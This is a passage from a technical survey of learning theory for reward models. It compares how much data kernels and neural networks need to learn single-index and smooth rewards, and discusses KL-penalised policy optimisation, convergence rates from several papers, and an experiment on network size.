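y·e^(y/β) = y + y²/β + …,

and y² does correlate with u² − 1. Without noise, the average of their product is 192, so the weighted labels contain a quadratic signal of about 192/β when β is large.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For polynomials bounded above, it is at most 2, because very low scores occur only where u is far from zero. A label that records whether a score is very low therefore correlates with u² − 1.

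Higuchi and colleagues show that a constant fraction of the neurons reach a clear alignment with θ after a number of scores of order

β^(2(I−1)) · d,

up to logarithms, where I is the lowest power of the reward that has the signal. In the example, I = 2. Their general formula has d^(p−1) in place of d when the generative exponent p exceeds 2, which cannot happen for these rewards. The following table ignores constants and logarithms, and the middle row applies the same growth argument to unweighted scores.

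| Method, at d = 4,096 | Quadratic reward, 1 − u² | Fourth-degree example |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | 8.4 million | 12 trillion |
| Network, unweighted scores | 4,096 | 69 billion |
| Network, weighted scores | 4,096 | 4,096 × β² |

The proof requires β to exceed a threshold that does not grow with d. Earlier work allowed the threshold to grow with powers of log d, which would have made the weights nearly equal and weakened the signal. Close alignment takes more data than initial progress. Reaching a cosine of 1 − ε requires on the order of d/ε² scores, or about 410,000 for a cosine of 0.9 at d = 4,096, before constants and the factor in β. Although the separation from kernels is very large, this is still a lot of scores for a human dataset.

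The theorem covers only numerical scores. The reweighting has no counterpart for comparisons, because every function of a two-valued label is linear in that label. But people's choices already transform the reward, since a response's probability of beating a random rival is an increasing, bounded function of its reward. In the fourth-degree example, suppose people always choose the better of two independent responses, and the label is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average of the label times (u² − 1) is then 0.38, so the first steps of ordinary training on comparisons would contain the quadratic signal that raw scores lack. This calculation covers only the start of training and is not a recovery theorem.

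### What the learned direction means for the policy

The second stage matters because the developer will optimise the fitted reward. For a single-index reward with a rounded peak, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength ρ concentrates in a band around the peak whose width is of order √ρ. A share of order √ρ of the original responses lies in that band, so the largest density ratio between the optimised and original policies is of order 1/√ρ. At ρ = 0.01 this ratio is about 10, ignoring constants, whatever the value of d. The general upper limit for rewards between 0 and 1 is e^(1/ρ), which is e^100 at the same ρ. A low-dimensional reward is therefore easier to learn and also shifts the distribution less when it is optimised.

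Higuchi and colleagues measure the true reward lost relative to a target policy, which may have its own penalty strength. One part of the loss comes from the difference between the two strengths. Another comes from restricting the policy to a bounded region, which the proof needs because a fitted polynomial could otherwise grow without limit. The rest comes from learning. When the ridge fit weights each response by e^(y/ρ) and the peak is rounded, the learning part is at most of order

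coverage × [ρ^(−7/4) (1/N + ε) + ρ^(−11/8) n₂^(−1/4)],

where n₂ is the number of scores in the second stage. The exponent 1/4 is slow because it combines the slow rate n₂^(−1/2) for squared error with the square root that converts squared error into lost reward. Halving the last term takes 16 times the data. If ρ is halved, keeping that term constant takes about 45 times the data, and more if coverage worsens. A developer with limited data may therefore do better with a stronger penalty than the target policy uses.

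The guarantee becomes much weaker if the weights are computed from an existing reward model, as a developer might do in practice. The proof allows the density ratio to grow like ρ^(−D), where D is the number of independent directions among θ and all the neurons. Halving ρ can then require 2^(4+D) times the data, or about 17 million times for D = 20. Only a fraction of the neurons align with θ, and those only imperfectly, so D will usually grow with the size of the network. A larger N reduces the approximation error 1/N but may worsen the exponent. The paper notes that more information about the peaks of the existing model can reduce this exponent. The mechanism itself is plausible, because a flawed reward model can put most of the weight on a few unusual responses, whose errors then dominate the next fit.

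### Rates for deep networks

The single-index result relies on the special structure of f*. If f* is only known to have s derivatives in d dimensions, no estimator, including a deep network, can improve on the exponent in the minimax rate of n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for squared error over this class. A well-chosen kernel attains this rate, and a network can match it.

Three analyses of deep networks trained on comparisons reach different rates for such rewards. Luo, Ge and colleagues bound the squared error at order n^(−s/(2s+d)), which has half the classical exponent. The exponent is smaller because two steps in their proof each give the square root of what a sharper argument could give. The first step bounds the excess loss from approximating f* in proportion to the approximation error, although the loss is quadratic near its minimum. The second bounds the sampling error for all networks in the class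 at once, instead of only those close to f*.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, prescribe the same width and nearly the same depth, and prove the classical rate up to logarithms. Their model adds a separate score for each item to a smooth function of the item's description, which suits data such as tennis results, where the same players meet repeatedly. The separate scores add a term of order (number of items)/n to the squared error. This term does not shrink as n grows in a reward-modelling dataset where every comparison introduces two new responses, so separate scores make sense only for something that recurs, such as the language model that wrote the response.

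Sun and colleagues study a network on a known embedding and bound a capped version of its excess logistic loss by n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, comes from a condition on how rarely choice probabilities come close to 0 or 1. Bounded rewards satisfy this condition with a = 1, which gives the classical exponent, but the constant in the condition is about 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. The dimension in the rate is d rather than 2d, as with the difference kernel.

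| Result | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error at s = 2, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, Ge and colleagues | s/(2s+d) | 128 times |
| Sun and colleagues, a = 0 | s/(s+d) | 64 times |
| Sun and colleagues, a = 1 | 2s/(2s+d) | 11 times |
| Luo, Fang and colleagues, smooth function only | 2s/(2s+d) | 11 times |
| Well-chosen kernel | 2s/(2s+d) | 11 times |
| Best possible for a single-index reward | 2s/(2s+1) | 2.4 times |

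Networks can outperform a fixed kernel in the case shown in the last row. Sun and colleagues build on work by Schmidt-Hieber, who showed that deep networks achieve near-optimal rates for functions composed of simpler steps. The rate then depends on how many variables each step combines instead of on d. For example, a reward might combine many entries into an accuracy score and a tone score, then combine those two scores. A rotation-invariant kernel on evenly spread data cannot use such structure. By the same averaging argument as before, a single-index reward is as hard for this kernel to learn as a general function of d variables.

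These rates apply to idealised fits. Luo, Fang and colleagues state that their bounds apply to the global maximum of the likelihood, which gradient training may not find. Sun and colleagues require a training loss close to the global minimum and a limited number of non-zero weights. Higuchi and colleagues analyse a training procedure, but only for one hidden direction and Gaussian inputs.

Even a network suited to the reward's structure can fail if it is trained on the wrong data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026) study rewards with infinitely many nested levels, each visible only after a response has solved the previous one. In a proof, for instance, the choice of theorem has to be right before the details of applying it matter. The i-th level contributes in proportion to i^(−γ), with γ above 1. They train a Transformer on noisy numerical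 rewards and repeatedly collect new responses from the updated policy. For a fixed number of prompts and a weak KL penalty, the regret is of order n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)), up to logarithms, and no method has a better exponent.

If all responses come from the original policy, the regret may fall only logarithmically with the number of responses, whatever the estimator. The separation here therefore comes from how the data are collected rather than from the choice between a network and a kernel. Suppose each level is visible in a quarter of the responses that reach the one before. Then 10,000 responses to a prompt reveal about seven levels, and 100 million reveal about 13. With γ = 2, the unseen levels are together worth roughly one over the number of levels seen, so halving the loss requires squaring the number of responses.

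### An experiment on network size

Luo, Ge and colleagues also tested how network size affects regret, using the ten-dimensional synthetic prompts from their experiment on ambiguous labels. The two responses to a prompt s had rewards of ±2 sin(4φ(s) · w*), where φ takes the sine of each entry of s, so the reward is a single-index function of φ(s). They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times.

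Regret fell as networks grew wider and deeper, then rose for the largest ones. A broad range of sizes in between gave nearly the lowest regret. The pattern was the same under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models and for two other reward curves. A developer training from scratch can therefore choose from a wide range of sizes, though a network can still be too large.

The theory matches the direction of this trade-off but not the network sizes. For s = 2, the width in the theorem is about one million and the depth about 48,000, far outside the range tested. The theorem's bound on the sampling error also grows with the number of weights. A network of width 64 and depth 4, the size used in the ambiguous-label experiment, has about 13,000 weights. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for this network is 1.8, well above the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, so counting weights doesn't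 explain why so many sizes worked.

The reported number of weights ranges from 64 to about 20 million, but a network of width 4,096 and depth 13 would have about 200 million, so the largest networks may have been smaller than the stated grid implies. The result also provides little evidence about fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

The experiment included no kernel estimator, so it doesn't show whether feature learning helped. It probably would help, because the sine completes about two full waves over the typical range of inputs, and a polynomial needs a high degree to approximate that. In ten dimensions, there are 8,008 polynomial terms up to degree 6 and 184,756 up to degree 10, while the dataset has 16,384 comparisons. Running a Gaussian kernel on the same data would be a useful test and take little compute.

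### Kernels that adapt to the labels

A defender of spectral theory can reply that the kernel can adapt to the data. One approach fits a reward with an ordinary kernel, finds the directions in which the fitted reward changes most, stretches the inputs along those directions and fits again. For a single-index reward, the gradient of f* is always parallel to θ, so a perfect first fit would produce a kernel that depends only on the inputs' components along θ.

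Even a poor first fit can be used to estimate θ. Suppose the reward is quadratic with variance 1, and we have 100,000 scores, each with noise of variance 1, for inputs in 4,096 dimensions. A rotation-invariant kernel explains at most 1.2 per cent of the reward's variance. But the quadratic part of its fit is close to a multiple of xᵀAx, where A is the average of yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ minus its rotation-invariant part. Because the signal in A lies in one direction and the errors are spread over millions of entries, the top eigenvector of A is within about 20 degrees of θ. A second fit that emphasises this direction can be far more accurate, so the lower bound for fixed kernels does not apply to kernels that adapt.

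Adaptation still requires its own assumption about f*. For the fourth-degree reward, the raw scores have no correlation with u² − 1, so A contains no signal on average and its top eigenvector is essentially random. Transforming the scores first would fix this, but a suitable transformation depends on the unknown curve. The analyst must also choose in advance whether to look for one direction, a few directions or nested steps. This choice plays the same role as the source condition, because the adapted kernel has a fast rate if the reward has the structure that the adaptation can find.

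Using the same labels to adapt the kernel and fit the reward creates another problem, because the rates assume that the kernel is independent of the label noise. Splitting the data restores independence, as in the second stage of Higuchi and colleagues. The usual theorems then apply to the second fit, but the smoothness r of the reward relative to the new kernel depends on how well the first stage worked, which those theorems do not predict.

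### Analysing the kernel after training

Another response is to train the network as usual and then apply spectral theory to its final kernel. The developer could estimate α and r from the final embeddings, as for a frozen language model. The final kernel describes the trained model better than the initial kernel does.

If the developer uses the training comparisons for this, the answer can be badly wrong. For example, a linear head with 4,096 weights can fit 5,000 comparisons whose labels are coin tosses. If the fitted reward is then the only feature in a new kernel, the effective dimension is at most 1, and the feature orders every training pair correctly because it was fitted to those labels. The variance formula gives an estimated excess loss of about 1/(2n), or 0.0001, but the model is right on only half of new comparisons.

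A developer could train the network on half the comparisons, freeze it, and refit the last layer on the other half, so that the same data isn't used both to learn the features and to fit the last layer. The theory of penalised logistic regression then applies exactly to the refit, and the estimates of α and r are not biased by reusing the training data. However, each stage uses fewer comparisons.

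The developer still cannot predict the benefit of more data. A rate describes how the error falls as n grows with the kernel held fixed, but a network trained on twice as many comparisons would have a different kernel, with its own α and r. If the new features are better, the fixed-kernel rate understates the improvement. Predicting the improvement requires a theory of how the features depend on n, which exists only for simplified models such as the Gaussian single-index reward.
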